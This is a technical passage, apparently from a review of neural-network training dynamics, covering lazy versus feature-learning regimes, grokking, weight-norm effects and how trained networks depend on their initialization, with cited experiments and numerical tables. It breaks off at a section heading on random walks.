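Geiger and colleagues trained fully connected networks with three hidden layers to sort pictures of clothes from the Fashion-MNIST data set into two groups. They subtracted each network's initial output from its current output, multiplied the difference by α, and varied α over 11 orders of magnitude. Because the output layer had the multiplier 1/√h, where h is the width, α = 1 gives the kernel parametrization and α = 1/√h gives the mean-field one.

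The relative kernel change depended on α√h. A network of width 100 with α = 1 and one of width 10,000 with α = 0.1 both have α√h = 10, so their kernels should change by about the same fraction. In the lazy regime, the relative kernel change was proportional to 1/(α√h). This fits the earlier argument that each hidden unit's contribution has to change by about 1/(α√h) when the total multiplier is α/√h. When α√h was at least 1,000, the test error of wide networks matched that of a kernel frozen at initialization.

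The crossover to feature learning came where the change in the kernel was about as large as the initial kernel. In the feature-learning regime, the relative change grew like (α√h)^(−1.3), so reducing α√h tenfold made the change about 20 times as large. Geiger and colleagues explain this with a rough argument about growing weights. Once the hidden units have started to move together, the output still has to grow by a factor of about 1/(α√h). A network with L hidden layers has L + 1 layers of weights to share this growth, so each grows by the (L + 1)th root of the factor. Each slope contains a product of L of these layers, and the kernel contains products of two slopes, so the predicted change grows like (α√h)^(−2L/(L + 1)). For three hidden layers, the exponent is −1.5.

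The crossover between lazy training and feature learning is gradual. In *A Phase Diagram for Deep Learning*, Geiger, Petrini and Wyart (2020) draw the boundary at a relative kernel change of 1, and report that other thresholds give a boundary of similar shape.

Because α√h grows with width, widening a network at fixed α eventually makes it lazy. This explains a puzzling earlier finding that the average prediction of many networks was most accurate at a finite width. Beyond that width, the networks were moving into the lazy regime, which suited the task less well.

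### Which networks do better lazy

Geiger and colleagues then compared the test errors of the two regimes for several architectures and data sets. Each task used 10,000 training images, with the classes merged into two groups.

| Network | Images | Better regime |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 3 hidden layers | MNIST digits | Lazy |
| Fully connected, 3 hidden layers | EMNIST letters | Lazy |
| Fully connected, 3 or 9 hidden layers | Fashion-MNIST clothes | Lazy |
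| Fully connected, 3 hidden layers | CIFAR-10 photographs | Lazy |
| Fully connected, 5 hidden layers | MNIST, reduced to 10 numbers per image | Feature learning, narrowly |
| Convolutional, 4 hidden layers | CIFAR-10 photographs | Feature learning |
| Convolutional, 4 hidden layers | Fashion-MNIST clothes | Unclear |

The fully connected networks performed better in the lazy regime on all four full image datasets, and on CIFAR-10 they did so with both gradient flow and Adam. The convolutional network trained on Fashion-MNIST performed best in a narrow range of intermediate α.

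These results limit what we can conclude from the VGG-11 experiment, in which accuracy fell as α rose. VGG-11 is convolutional, and Chizat and colleagues' other evidence came from a task in which a student network could recover a teacher network's features. In fully connected networks trained on real images, letting the features change usually made the predictions worse.

*A Phase Diagram for Deep Learning* reports that the regime with the lower error also has the steeper learning curve, meaning that its error falls faster as the training set grows. The training sets were small, but if this continues on larger ones, the lazy regime's advantage would grow.

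It is still unclear why the architectures differ. One hypothesis, which the same review takes from Mallat and Bruna, is that convolutional networks learn to ignore small, smooth deformations of an image, such as a slightly stretched digit. A fully connected network could represent the same insensitivity, but such networks classify images much less well, so they presumably don't learn it. If so, they might gain little from changing their features.

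### The first few passes through the data

Fort and colleagues tracked the kernel throughout training, not just at the start and end. Their main network was ResNet-20, a 20-layer residual network, trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. They used standard settings, including SGD with momentum and a learning rate of 0.1, so training was far from gradient flow.

Fort and colleagues calculated the kernel's speed by dividing the kernel distance between two moments 0.4 passes through the data apart by that interval. The kernel changed very fast during the first two or three passes, then slowed to a low, roughly constant speed for the rest of training. The slowdown doesn't depend on the usual practice of lowering the learning rate late in training, because the same pattern appeared when they kept the rate constant. They found similar patterns in a wider residual network, a simple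 six-layer convolutional network and versions of ResNet-20 without batch normalization, a standard step that rescales activations using the statistics of each batch.

The researchers also tested when the order of the data starts to matter less. At various points in training, they made two copies of the network and trained them on differently shuffled batches. They then mixed the copies' weights in varying proportions and measured the error barrier, which is how far the error rose above the average error of the two copies. When the copies separated at the start of training, the barrier was high, so they had ended in different low-loss regions. The barrier fell together with the kernel's speed, and was close to zero for copies that separated after two to five passes through the data.

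Early training therefore had several possible outcomes, and the order of the batches partly determined which one a network reached. This provides some evidence that alternatives existed, which the second claim about distance requires. It doesn't show that SGD compared them, since each run followed one path and the researchers found the other outcomes only by training more copies. Copies that separated later in training still made somewhat different predictions, even though they shared a low-loss region.

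### Linearizing after training has begun

Fort and colleagues tested whether a kernel whose change has slowed is good enough to finish the training. They trained the full network for a certain number of passes, replaced it with its linear approximation at that point, and trained the linear model for another 200 passes. Starting the linear model at pass zero gives ordinary lazy training with the initial kernel.

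Linearizing the network after only three or four passes of full training cut its error to at most a third of what it was with the initial kernel. When linearized after 30 to 90 passes, the network essentially matched one given 200 passes of full training. The comparison somewhat favored the linear model, because its training was stopped at the point of lowest test error.

The remaining gap could come from the linearization, the lower learning rate, or both. Linear training used a rate of 0.001, a hundredth of the usual one. In a control experiment, the full network also continued at this low rate. It beat the linear model only if the switch came within the first few passes through the data, and after that the two did about equally well. So the nonlinearity matters at the very beginning even with small steps, while later improvements in the kernel seem to depend on large steps.

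A network's kernel can change substantially within the first few passes through the training data, and the network can then behave much like a linear model around the weights it has reached. Such a network isn't lazy, because the linear approximation around its initial weights soon fails. A kernel method can still describe much of its later training, but only with a kernel that the network has learned from the data.

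The linear model starts with the outputs of a partly trained network, so its low error doesn't come from the kernel alone. Geiger and colleagues tested the kernel of a fully trained network by using it for kernel learning, and got essentially the same test error as the network itself. The learned kernel therefore seems to contain most of what the network gained from training.

Good performance by the linear model also doesn't prove that the real network is nearly linear. In the wider residual network, the linearized model again improved once full training had run for a while. But when Fort and colleagues put the linearized model's final weights back into the real network, its accuracy didn't improve. The linear model had moved beyond the region where it approximated the network, though it was still useful as a separate model.

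### A new linear approximation at every step

Instead of choosing one moment for the linear approximation, we can make a new one before each training step. Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar (2024), in *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens*, add up the linear predictions for all the steps:

f(x; θ_T) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + Σₜ ∇f(x; θₜ₋₁) · (θₜ − θₜ₋₁)

Each term multiplies the latest change in the weights by the slopes just before that change. The two-weight network, whose output is w₂w₁ at input 1, shows the difference. The table gives the predictions after training has raised the real output from 2 to the target of 6.

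| Learning rate | Real output | New approximation at each step | One approximation at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.00 | 5.56 | 5.14 |
| 0.01 | 6.00 | 5.96 | 5.10 |

Smaller steps make the first kind of approximation more accurate, because each approximation has to hold only over a shorter distance. They don't improve the second kind, which uses the initial slopes over the whole distance.

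Jeffares and colleagues tested this on a three-layer network of width 200, trained on 1,000 MNIST images to tell 3s from 5s. The step-by-step approximation was orders of magnitude more accurate than the single one, and its error was negligible at small learning rates. AdamW needed a lower learning rate than SGD for the approximation to be equally accurate, because it takes larger steps.

Any network trained with small enough steps is nearly linear in this sense, whether or not it learns features. A lazy network adds up corrections that all use the same kernel, while a feature-learning network uses a slightly different kernel for each correction.

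With the squared loss, the step-by-step approximation also expresses each prediction as a weighted sum of the training labels. Jeffares and colleagues used these weights to measure how complex the learned function is, counting a prediction as simpler if it averages over many labels. They trained networks with one hidden layer to tell cats from dogs. Once the networks were wide enough to fit the training set perfectly, widening them further made predictions on training images still more complex but predictions on test images simpler. This may partly explain why very wide networks can fit every training example and still do well on new ones.

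Jeffares and colleagues also returned to the merging of copies that share their early training. If the slopes no longer change after the copies separate, the output is linear in the weights from then on, so averaging the weights gives the same predictions as averaging the outputs. Because averaging outputs rarely hurts, the barrier between the copies should then disappear. In a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, the barrier disappeared as the slopes became more stable, especially those of the output layer. But the slopes in other layers kept changing, and they conclude that these networks "do not train fully linearly".

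Training the network first on another data set, pictures of house numbers, lowered the barrier. The slopes of the hidden and output layers then settled earlier, but those of the batch normalization weights changed more than before. Simon and colleagues cite Malladi and colleagues (2023) and Ren and Sutherland (2025) as evidence that fine-tuning a language model, or training it further after its initial training, is also nearly linear.

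### Easy examples come first

A changing kernel also affects the order in which a network learns its training examples. In lazy training, the initial kernel determines how fast the network learns each pattern of outputs. When the kernel changes, the targets can also affect these speeds.

George, Lajoie and Baratin (2022), in *Lazy vs hasty*, solve a small model of this kind. In a case with two examples, the outputs are w₁² and w₂²/2, and the targets are 0.5 and 4. Both weights start at about 0.045. Under gradient flow, each output reaches half its target at the following times.

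| Training | First example (target 0.5) | Second example (target 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Linearized | 86 | 346 |
| Full | 2.8 | 1.0 |

The first output has twice the initial slope of the second, so its error shrinks four times as fast in the linearized model. In the full model, each weight at first grows at a rate proportional to its own size, and the larger target makes the second weight grow four times as fast as the first. The slopes grow with the weights, so the full model fits both examples faster than the linearized model does, and it fits the second before the first.

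George and colleagues then trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with α = 1 and α = 100. They ranked the images by how reliably networks classified each one correctly when it was left out of training, and split them into ten groups. At α = 100, the kernel, the hidden representations and the on-off states of the ReLUs barely changed during training. Feature learning (α = 1) is faster overall, so they compared the two networks at equal average training loss. Both learned the easy images first, but the gap between easy and hard images was larger at α = 1.

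In a second experiment, 15% of the training images had random wrong labels. At first, both networks learned only the correct labels, and their loss on the mislabelled images rose. The linearized network started to memorize the wrong labels when its loss on the correct ones had fallen to about 1.5, while the feature-learning network didn't start until its loss had fallen to about 1.25. The feature-learning network also reached a lower test loss. Learning the easy examples first therefore helps when the data contain labelling errors, provided that training stops before the network memorizes the errors.

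The same tendency can do harm when the easy examples share a misleading clue. George and colleagues trained networks to recognize blond people in photographs of celebrities, where 24% of the women but only 2% of the men were blond. They also trained networks to tell water birds from land birds in images where most birds appear against a matching background. On test sets where the clue didn't help, the linearized networks were more accurate early in training because they relied less on sex or background. This advantage mostly disappeared later, and the feature-learning networks ended slightly ahead on the birds.

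## Networks that start lazy and change later

In Fort and colleagues' image classifiers, the kernel changed fastest during the first few passes through the data. Some networks instead fit their training data early and learn to handle new inputs much later. Power and colleagues discovered this behavior, known as grokking, in 2022.

The usual task is modular addition: adding two numbers below p and keeping the remainder after division by p. Researchers train the network on some of the p² pairs of numbers and test it on the rest. In one experiment in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (2023), training accuracy reached 100% after a million steps, while test accuracy was still close to chance. Test accuracy jumped to 100% only after about ten million steps.

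### Fitting with the initial kernel

*Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2023) explains the delay between fitting the training data and generalizing as a shift from lazy training to feature learning. The network starts out lazy and fits the training data roughly as its linearized version would. If the initial kernel suits the task badly, this fit predicts new inputs poorly. But the network isn't perfectly lazy, so its features slowly change until it generalizes.

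They tested this on inputs with D random coordinates. The target is half the square of one weighted sum of them, ½(β·x)², and the network is

f(x) = (α/N) Σᵢ φ(wᵢ·x), with φ(h) = h + (ε/2)h²

Only the weights wᵢ are trained. The squared term lets the network represent the target, but the initial kernel strongly favors linear functions. Its eigenvalues are 1/D for linear functions and of order 1/D² for nearly all quadratic ones. The lazy network therefore first fits a linear function to the training targets, although the target function has no linear part. Learning the target with the initial kernel takes a number of examples proportional to D², whereas a network whose weights turn towards β needs a number roughly proportional to D. Ignoring constants, if D is 100, then 1,000 examples are enough for feature learning but not for the kernel.

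Kumar and colleagues used plain gradient descent without weight decay. The test loss rose while the network's linear part grew, then fell as the weights aligned with β. A larger output scale α lengthened the delay, and a small one removed it. A smaller ε, which makes the kernel fit the task worse, also lengthened the delay, but it lowered the final test loss because the network had to learn new features. The delay occurred only with an intermediate amount of data. The network never generalized with 50 examples, generalized late with 120, and showed no delay with 500.

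They also trained a network with one hidden layer on modular addition, again without weight decay. It classified all the training pairs correctly after about 2,000 passes and generalized after 3,000 to 4,000. This delay has the same form as the tenfold one above but is much shorter.

Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do You Grok?*, support this account with a proof. In the kernel regime, a model that treats all the numbers alike can't learn modular addition unless it is trained on at least a fixed fraction of all the pairs, however large p is. They also found that two-layer networks and simple transformers left the kernel regime only after fitting the training data.

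### Whether the weights have to shrink

Earlier explanations of grokking relied on the weight norm. Liu and colleagues (2022) induced grokking by enlarging the initial weights, and concluded that generalizing solutions have smaller norms. Varma and colleagues (2023) proposed that a network contains a memorizing mechanism and a generalizing one. The generalizing mechanism achieves the same loss with smaller weights, so weight decay gradually favors it.

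Kumar and colleagues reply that the weight norm rose during training in both of their experiments. They argue that large initial weights cause grokking by making the network lazy. In a network that Liu and colleagues had made to grok on MNIST digits, reducing α removed the delay without changing the initial norm. They accept that weight decay can help, probably because it keeps changing the kernel. In a one-layer transformer, raising weight decay from 1 to 5 removed the delay, and then raising α from 0.5 to 1.4 brought it back.

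These counterexamples show that grokking doesn't require a falling norm, but a falling norm can still produce it. The diagonal network from the section on exactly solvable models shows how. Its one training example has inputs 2 and 1 and a target of 5, and all its weights start at 10. Suppose only the first input matters, so the correct coefficients are 2.5 and 0. Without weight decay, training stops at coefficients of 2 and 1.

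Weight decay of strength λ shrinks every weight at the same relative rate, so the coefficients at time t are almost the same as if the weights had started at 10e^(−λt) and trained without decay. The network moves from the lazy solution to the sparse one, passing through the solutions for smaller and smaller initial weights. With λ = 0.01, gradient flow gives the following values.

| Time | Equivalent initial weight | Second coefficient (correct value 0) | Displacement |
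|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| 230 | 1 | 0.92 | 17.89 |
| 461 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 19.05 |
| 691 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 19.19 |

The output on the training example stays within 0.003 of its target in every row. *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* proves a similar result for a broad class of networks. With large initial weights and small weight decay, training moves sharply from the kernel solution to one that meets the conditions for the smallest weight norm. According to *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025), the second phase is a slow drift along the set of weights with zero training loss. Without weight decay, the change of regime tends to be much later and less sharp.

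### Holding the norm fixed

In the diagonal network, doubling the weight decay halves the delay. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) predicts the same for modular addition, and also predicts that the delay is inversely proportional to the learning rate. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, found weaker effects across 384 configurations of small networks. Doubling the weight decay shortened the time to generalization by about 36%, and doubling the learning rate by about 29%. Doubling the amount of data cut the time to roughly a quarter.

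Such correlations don't show that the norm itself matters. In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does by holding the norm constant once the network had memorized the training pairs, rescaling all the weights after every step. The table gives the median number of steps before a small fully connected network generalized. The held norm is relative to the norm at which the network generalizes without rescaling.

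| Held norm | Learning rate 0.001 | Learning rate 0.008 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1,492 | 587 |
| 1.00 | 4,077 | 1,256 |
| 1.15 | 13,426 | 8,007 |
| 1.30 | 27,925 | 16,893 |

The network generalized at every norm, so generalization didn't require a particular one. But at the lower learning rate, raising the norm by about half made the delay 19 times as long. Increasing the learning rate eightfold shortened the delay by a factor of only 1.7 to 3.2. At the lower learning rate, no network held at the highest norm generalized within 20,000 steps, so in a shorter experiment, a large norm would have appeared to prevent generalization.

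Rescaling the weights once changed the delay by at most about 15%, because training soon restored the usual norm. Starting with smaller weights made little difference for the same reason. These results are compatible with the effect of initial norm that Liu and colleagues found, since larger initial weights can still make a network lazy if weight decay doesn't shrink them quickly.

The experiment shows that the norm can control the delay, but not why. Larger weights may slow generalization because they make the network lazier, as Kumar and colleagues would expect. The effect also depends on the architecture. It was even steeper in a one-layer transformer without layer normalization, a step that rescales each activation vector to a standard size. With layer normalization, which makes the size of most weights irrelevant to the output, holding the norm of a group of weights above its usual value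 at most about doubled the delay. On a second task, the delay at large norms only partly reappeared.

### Transformers that may never be lazy

*Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias* questions whether transformers are lazy before they generalize. It studies one-layer transformers trained with AdamW on 30% of the pairs for p = 113. At fixed weight decay, a higher learning rate shortened the delay before generalization. Multiplying the outputs by a larger α slowed generalization only if the learning rate was lowered too. At a constant learning rate, a larger α sped it up. The paper attributes this speed-up to the conversion of outputs into probabilities. A larger α makes the probabilities more extreme, which changes the gradients even if the network is no lazier.

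The paper also measured the effective rank of the last hidden activations on the training pairs, which is roughly the number of directions in which they vary. This rank changed continuously throughout training, so the features were already changing while the network memorized the pairs. The delay also depended on the architecture and was shortest when layer normalization applied only to the inputs of the fully connected layers. Without this normalization, these layers relied heavily on the size of their inputs while the network was memorizing, which seems to be a shortcut that generalizes badly.

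The evidence on transformers is mixed. Mohamadi and colleagues' simple transformers stayed in the kernel regime until they had fitted the data, but Kumar and colleagues found that the loss of a transformer trained with AdamW quickly departed from that of its linearized version, even though the transformer grokked. They conclude that a change from lazy training to feature learning is sufficient but not necessary for delayed generalization.

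### Label noise as a way out

Random errors in the labels can also end lazy training. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD*, add σ or −σ at random to the target at every step. The linear network with two weights, w and a, keeps w² − a² constant only under gradient flow. In real gradient descent, a step with error e changes this difference by

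−η²e²(w² − a²)

for input 1. Without noise, the error goes to zero as the network fits its data, and the shrinking stops. With noise, the error is still σ or −σ at a perfect fit, and its sign doesn't matter because it is squared. If σ is 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.1, the difference shrinks by 0.25% per step.

In a wide lazy network, the outgoing weights start very small compared with the incoming ones, so it is mainly the first layer that shrinks. Zhang and colleagues call a network of width m lazy as long as each hidden unit's incoming weights are within 1/√m of their starting point. They prove that, with high probability, every unit has left this range after

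384√(log m) / (σ²η²√m)

steps. Halving the noise or the learning rate therefore makes the escape take four times as long. The theorem assumes a wide network, a small learning rate and a target function with small coefficients.

A network can leave the lazy regime in this sense without learning anything about the task, because its weights only have to move. Zhang and colleagues analyze the learning separately. They start at the point where label noise has already made the large initial weights small, then use gradient descent without noise, and find that the hidden units quickly align with the correct solution.

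When a wide residual network was trained on 64 CIFAR-10 images without label noise, its loss followed that of the linearized network. With label noise, the two losses diverged and the norm of the first layer fell. In a ResNet-18 trained on the full data set, randomly changing 5% to 20% of the labels at each step raised test accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points.

In Corlouer and colleagues' networks, SGD noise slowed learning without changing its order. These networks started with small, balanced layers, so there was little imbalance for the noise to remove, which may explain why it had less effect.

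### Displacement before and after generalization

When the diagonal network first fits its training example, its displacement is 0.08, or 0.4% of the final value. Anyone who measured it then would conclude that the network had found a solution close to its initialization, and would miss nearly all the movement that leads to the correct coefficients. By time 230, the displacement is 93% of its final value, which could suggest that the network has almost reached those coefficients, but the second coefficient has fallen only from 1.00 to 0.92. Most of the movement shrinks the weights with little effect on predictions, which then improve over a much shorter distance.

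*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) uses a more specific measure, the size of the weight vector's component along directions that don't affect the training outputs to first order. The loss gradient can't change this component, but weight decay can. The measure separated runs that generalized from runs that only fitted the training data.

Whether a network can keep changing after it fits the data also depends on whether fitting means zero training loss or 100% training accuracy. Plain gradient descent stops when the training loss is exactly zero, so the weights move no further unless weight decay or noise moves them. In Kumar and colleagues' experiment on modular addition, the training loss was still about 0.06 when training accuracy reached 100%, and this remaining loss was enough to drive the later changes.

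A large displacement by the time a network fits its training data doesn't imply good features either, because memorizing can require a lot of movement. In *Generalization in Deep Networks* (2019), networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 moved farther from initialization when more of the labels were wrong, especially with larger training sets. This agrees with the lazy formula, in which displacement grows when the labels align poorly with the kernel.

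Grokking provides some of the evidence that the second claim about distance requires. A single run first reaches a fit that memorizes and later moves to one that generalizes, so a generalizing fit existed that training didn't reach at first. In the diagonal network, however, weight decay steadily moves the weights from one fit to the other along a path determined by the initial weights and the data, without training ever comparing the two. *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (2026) describes something closer to a wide search. In its account, generalizing solutions occupy a much larger region of weight space than memorizing ones, but the network takes a long time to reach them because its gradients are weak once the training loss is low. A larger region would make generalizing solutions easier to find, but its size alone doesn't show that training tried many candidates on the way.

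## How much a trained network still depends on where it started

In the diagonal network, weight decay slowly removed the effect of large initial weights. To find out whether ordinary training does the same, we need to ask separately whether the result depends on the scale of the initial weights, the particular numbers drawn at that scale, and the order of the data. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) lists initialization, data shuffling and random alteration of the training images as separate sources of variation between runs. It also mentions small numerical differences in the computation, which researchers can switch off but can't control with a random seed.

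### The scale of the initial weights

Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, trained ResNet-9, a small residual network with batch normalization, on CIFAR-10. They multiplied the usual random initial weights by 25 factors from 0.1 to 2.5. At each factor, they trained a network with every combination of five optimizers, five batch sizes (the number of examples per step) and ten random seeds, for a total of 6,250 networks. Every run lasted 300 passes through the data, with a low learning rate that started at 0.001 and gradually decreased.

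From each run, they kept the version with the lowest loss on a separate set of validation images. They define *initialization memory* as the highest test accuracy at any scale minus the lowest, with accuracy at each scale averaged over seeds.

With plain SGD at batch size 128, test accuracy fell from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest. Networks at every scale fitted at least 99.5% of the training images, so the difference did not show up in training accuracy. Extending training to 5,000 passes left the gap in test accuracy essentially unchanged, though this control used only five scales and one seed.

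The spread was 4.3 points for Adam, 4.7 for AdamW and 4.0 for Muon, which rescales each matrix's update to be about equally strong in every direction. Adam used no weight decay here, so weight decay can't explain the difference. Adding momentum to SGD cut the spread from 22.8 to 10.9 points at batch size 16 but barely reduced it at 128.

SGD's results can also be independent of the initial scale. Das and colleagues tried a standard recipe with a learning rate of 0.1, momentum, weight decay and randomly flipped and cropped images. At batch size 128, SGD reached 94.2% from both the smallest and the largest scale, the only two they tested with this recipe.

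Keeping the effect of the initial scale isn't always harmful, because the initial scale may be a good one. At batch size 16 and the smallest initial scale, validation accuracy after all 300 passes was 89.0% using SGD with a low learning rate and 87.9% using Adam.

Doubling the weights of a layer followed by batch normalization doesn't change the network's output, which makes it less obvious why a large initial scale should hurt. But doubling the weights also halves their gradient, and because they are twice as long, a step at the same learning rate changes their direction only a quarter as much. Large initial weights may therefore make the hidden layers lazier, leaving more of the fitting to the output layer. This would agree with the earlier experiments in which larger initial weights hurt accuracy, but Das and colleagues measured accuracy and weight norms, not changes in the kernel.

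With SGD at a low learning rate, networks that started with larger norms also ended with larger norms. With Adam, AdamW and Muon, norms that started out different moved towards a common range. Das and colleagues warn that the final norm shows only whether a network has kept its initial scale, not how far its weights have moved. If two weights move from (3, 4) to (5, 0), their norm is 5 at both points, but the displacement is 4.47.

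At batch size 128, SGD's spread was slightly smaller for ResNet-110 (20.4 points) than for ResNet-9. This doesn't mean that the deeper networks depended less on their start, because they increasingly failed to fit even the training images at large scales.

### Three clocks

Das and colleagues argue that the number of passes through the data is the wrong measure of how long a network takes to lose its dependence on scale. They propose three "clocks" instead, one for each process that can remove the dependence. Each clock adds up a quantity over all the training steps k, where ηₖ is the learning rate at step k, b the batch size and λ the strength of weight decay:

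- SGD noise: (1/b) Σ ηₖ²
- Weight decay: λ Σ ηₖ
- Adaptive rescaling, as in Adam: Σ ηₖ

They derive these from linear networks. As in the analysis of label noise, they track a² − w² in the network with output aw, because gradient flow keeps this difference at its initial value while real training steps can change it. Suppose a = 2, w = 1, the target is 1 and the learning rate is 0.01. The difference starts at 3, and one step changes it as follows.

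| Type of step | New a | New w | Change in a² − w² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 1.990 | 0.980 | −0.0003 |
| Gradient descent with weight decay of 0.1 | 1.988 | 0.979 | −0.0063 |
| Equal step for both weights | 1.990 | 0.990 | −0.0200 |

As with label noise, plain gradient descent changes the difference only in proportion to η², and random batches keep changing it even when the network fits the data well on average. Larger batches average out more of this noise, which is why the first clock divides by b. Weight decay shrinks both weights, which shrinks the difference in proportion to λη. The last row imitates Adam's first step, which moves every weight by about the same amount. The two changes then no longer cancel, so the difference changes in proportion to η.

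The first clock's values are very small at low learning rates. The values below are for several of the SGD runs without weight decay and don't account for the gradual decrease in the learning rate.

| Batch size | Learning rate | Passes | SGD clock | Spread (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.001 | 300 | 0.0007 | 26.5 |
| 128 | 0.001 | 5,000 | 0.012 | about 26 |
| 16 | 0.001 | 300 | 0.047 | 22.8 |
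| 128 | 0.01 | 300 | 0.073 | 23.8 |
| 16 | 0.001 | 5,000 | 0.78 | 21.9 |
| 16 | 0.01 | 300 | 4.7 | 9.7 |
| 128 | 0.1 | 300 | 7.3 | 8.1 |

The spread falls substantially only once the clock passes about 1, which is why 5,000 passes reduced it so little. Increasing the learning rate tenfold advances the clock a hundredfold, whereas training ten times as long advances it only tenfold.

The weight decay clock also predicts the spread fairly well. At batch size 128, a learning rate of 0.01 with λ = 0.001 and a learning rate of 0.001 with λ = 0.01 both give a clock of 0.94, and their spreads were 17.4 and 18.5 points. Raising the clock to 4.7 reduced the spread to 0.9 points. In the linear model, a clock of 0.94 leaves about 15% of the initial difference between the layers, and a clock of 4.7 leaves less than 0.01%. Most of these settings had only one seed, so small differences between them mean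 little.

Das and colleagues also measured, throughout training, how steeply validation accuracy changed with the initial scale. When they plotted this against the appropriate measure of training time instead of the number of passes through the data, the curves for the five batch sizes roughly coincided for both SGD and Adam.

In a simulation of the two-weight network, Adam with exact gradients moved the difference only from −35 to about −27, then stalled because the network fit the data perfectly and the gradient vanished. With random batches, the difference went to about zero. So, at least in this model, Adam also needs some noise to completely remove the dependence on the initial weights.

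Das and colleagues present the clocks as a way to organize their results, not as a theorem about residual networks. The equations show how fast each process can change the difference between layers, but they don't guarantee that SGD noise or adaptive rescaling will shrink that difference. The experiments cover one data set and one family of networks, and vary only the overall scale. Networks that started at different scales and reached the same average accuracy may still have learned different functions, since they could misclassify different images.

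### The order of the data

Copies of one network start with the same scale and random draw, so any difference between them must arise during training. *Stuck in a What?* took the distance between its reshuffled copies as evidence that they had reached different local minima, but it didn't measure the loss at points between them.

The distance between two trained networks can't show on its own how much they still depend on where they started, because it doesn't determine whether the weights between them also fit. Suppose a model has output w₁ + w₂ and a target of 6. The weights (0.5, 5.5) and (5.5, 0.5) are 7.07 apart and both fit perfectly, as does every point on the straight line between them. If the output is w₁w₂ instead, (1, 6) and (6, 1) are also 7.07 apart and fit perfectly, but their midpoint gives 12.25.

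In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) directly test the straight line between the final weights of trained copies of a network. They use the error barrier, which Fort and colleagues compared with how fast the kernel changes. Their copies differ in random image alterations as well as data order. They call the copies linearly mode connected if the barrier stays below 2 percentage points across 30 evenly spaced mixtures of the final weights.

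When the copies separated at initialization, only LeNet, a small network trained on MNIST, passed. For all the larger networks, the error on the line between the copies rose to the level of random guessing. But every network passed if the copies separated later, often after only a small part of training.

| Network | Data | Share of training before copies stay connected | Test error then | Final test error | Final distance between copies, relative to total displacement |
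|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 3% | 25% | 8.3% | more than half |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 1.5% | 20% | 6.3% | more than half |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 20% | 55% | 24% | about a quarter |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | 16% | 33% | 22% | about half |

Copies that separate later have fewer steps in which to diverge, which could have produced this result by itself. To test this, Frankle and colleagues gave the CIFAR-10 copies a full-length training run after separation, with the learning rate schedule restarted. The barriers were indistinguishable from those in the original experiment.

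ResNet-20 and VGG-16 were still closer to their initial weights than to their final ones when later data order stopped creating a loss barrier, so the low-loss region where they would end was settled before they had moved most of the way there. ResNet-50 and Inception-v3 were closer to their final weights by that point.

The last column shows that a shared region can be very wide. The distance between copies decreased smoothly as they separated later in training, even around the point where the barrier disappeared. Frankle and colleagues conclude that weight distance has "no clear interpretation" here. The reshuffled copies in *Stuck in a What?* could therefore have been in a single low-loss region despite the distance between them. This is more plausible because LeNet, another small MNIST network, passed the test from initialization.

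Fort and colleagues also found that copies in the same region can still make different predictions. The number of test images that two copies classified differently stayed about the same for most separation times, whether or not there was a barrier.

### The particular random draw

Das and colleagues' seeds set both the initial weights and the data order, so their experiment can't separate their effects. Together, the two had little effect on average performance. For SGD at batch size 128, the standard deviation of test accuracy across seeds was under 1 point at each of the five scales for which the paper reports it, while the spread between scales was 26.5 points.

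The random draw of initial weights has a much larger effect on which region the network reaches. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) isolated this effect by training two copies of a network on the same data in the same order, with the only difference being a slight change to one copy's weights. Changing a single weight early in training was enough to create a loss barrier between the final networks. The same change later in training did not create a barrier, though larger changes still could.

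A network's final weights can depend on its exact initial weights even when its accuracy hardly does. If the data order and all other sources of randomness are fixed, the initial weights completely determine the outcome of training, but someone who knew them only approximately couldn't predict which region of weight space training would reach.

Kwok and colleagues reduced this sensitivity with wider or shallower networks and with a longer warm-up, in which the learning rate starts low and gradually rises, but they couldn't eliminate it near initialization. Pretrained networks were orders of magnitude less sensitive than randomly initialized ones, but more pretraining made some language models more sensitive again. A simple linear model of instability predicts that the distance between copies grows exponentially during training, but it didn't, and the distance correlated strongly with the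 barrier only in some settings.

In heavily pruned networks, the particular random draw of initial weights can affect accuracy too. Frankle and colleagues trained a ResNet-20, removed the smallest weights, reset the others to their initial values and trained again, repeating this until 8.6% of the weights remained. At a learning rate of 0.01, the pruned network reached 89.0% accuracy, about the same as the full one. With the same connections but newly drawn initial values, it reached 84.7%.

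At the standard learning rate of 0.1, with 16.8% of the weights left, the original initial values worked no better than new random ones, and both versions fell about 3 points short of the full network. Resetting the weights to their values after 500 training steps closed the gap, so the useful information came from early training rather than the random draw. The advantage of the original values at the lower rate doesn't show that the draw was unusually good, because the pruning procedure had chosen which connections to keep by training from those same values.

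## The path of a long training run compared with a random walk

A long training run can take hundreds of thousands of steps, many of them in unrelated directions because the batches are random. Weights that moved entirely at random would still end up some distance from their start, so part of any displacement may be accumulated noise. To judge a displacement, we need to know how far a random walk with the same number of steps would go.

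### How far noise alone carries the weights

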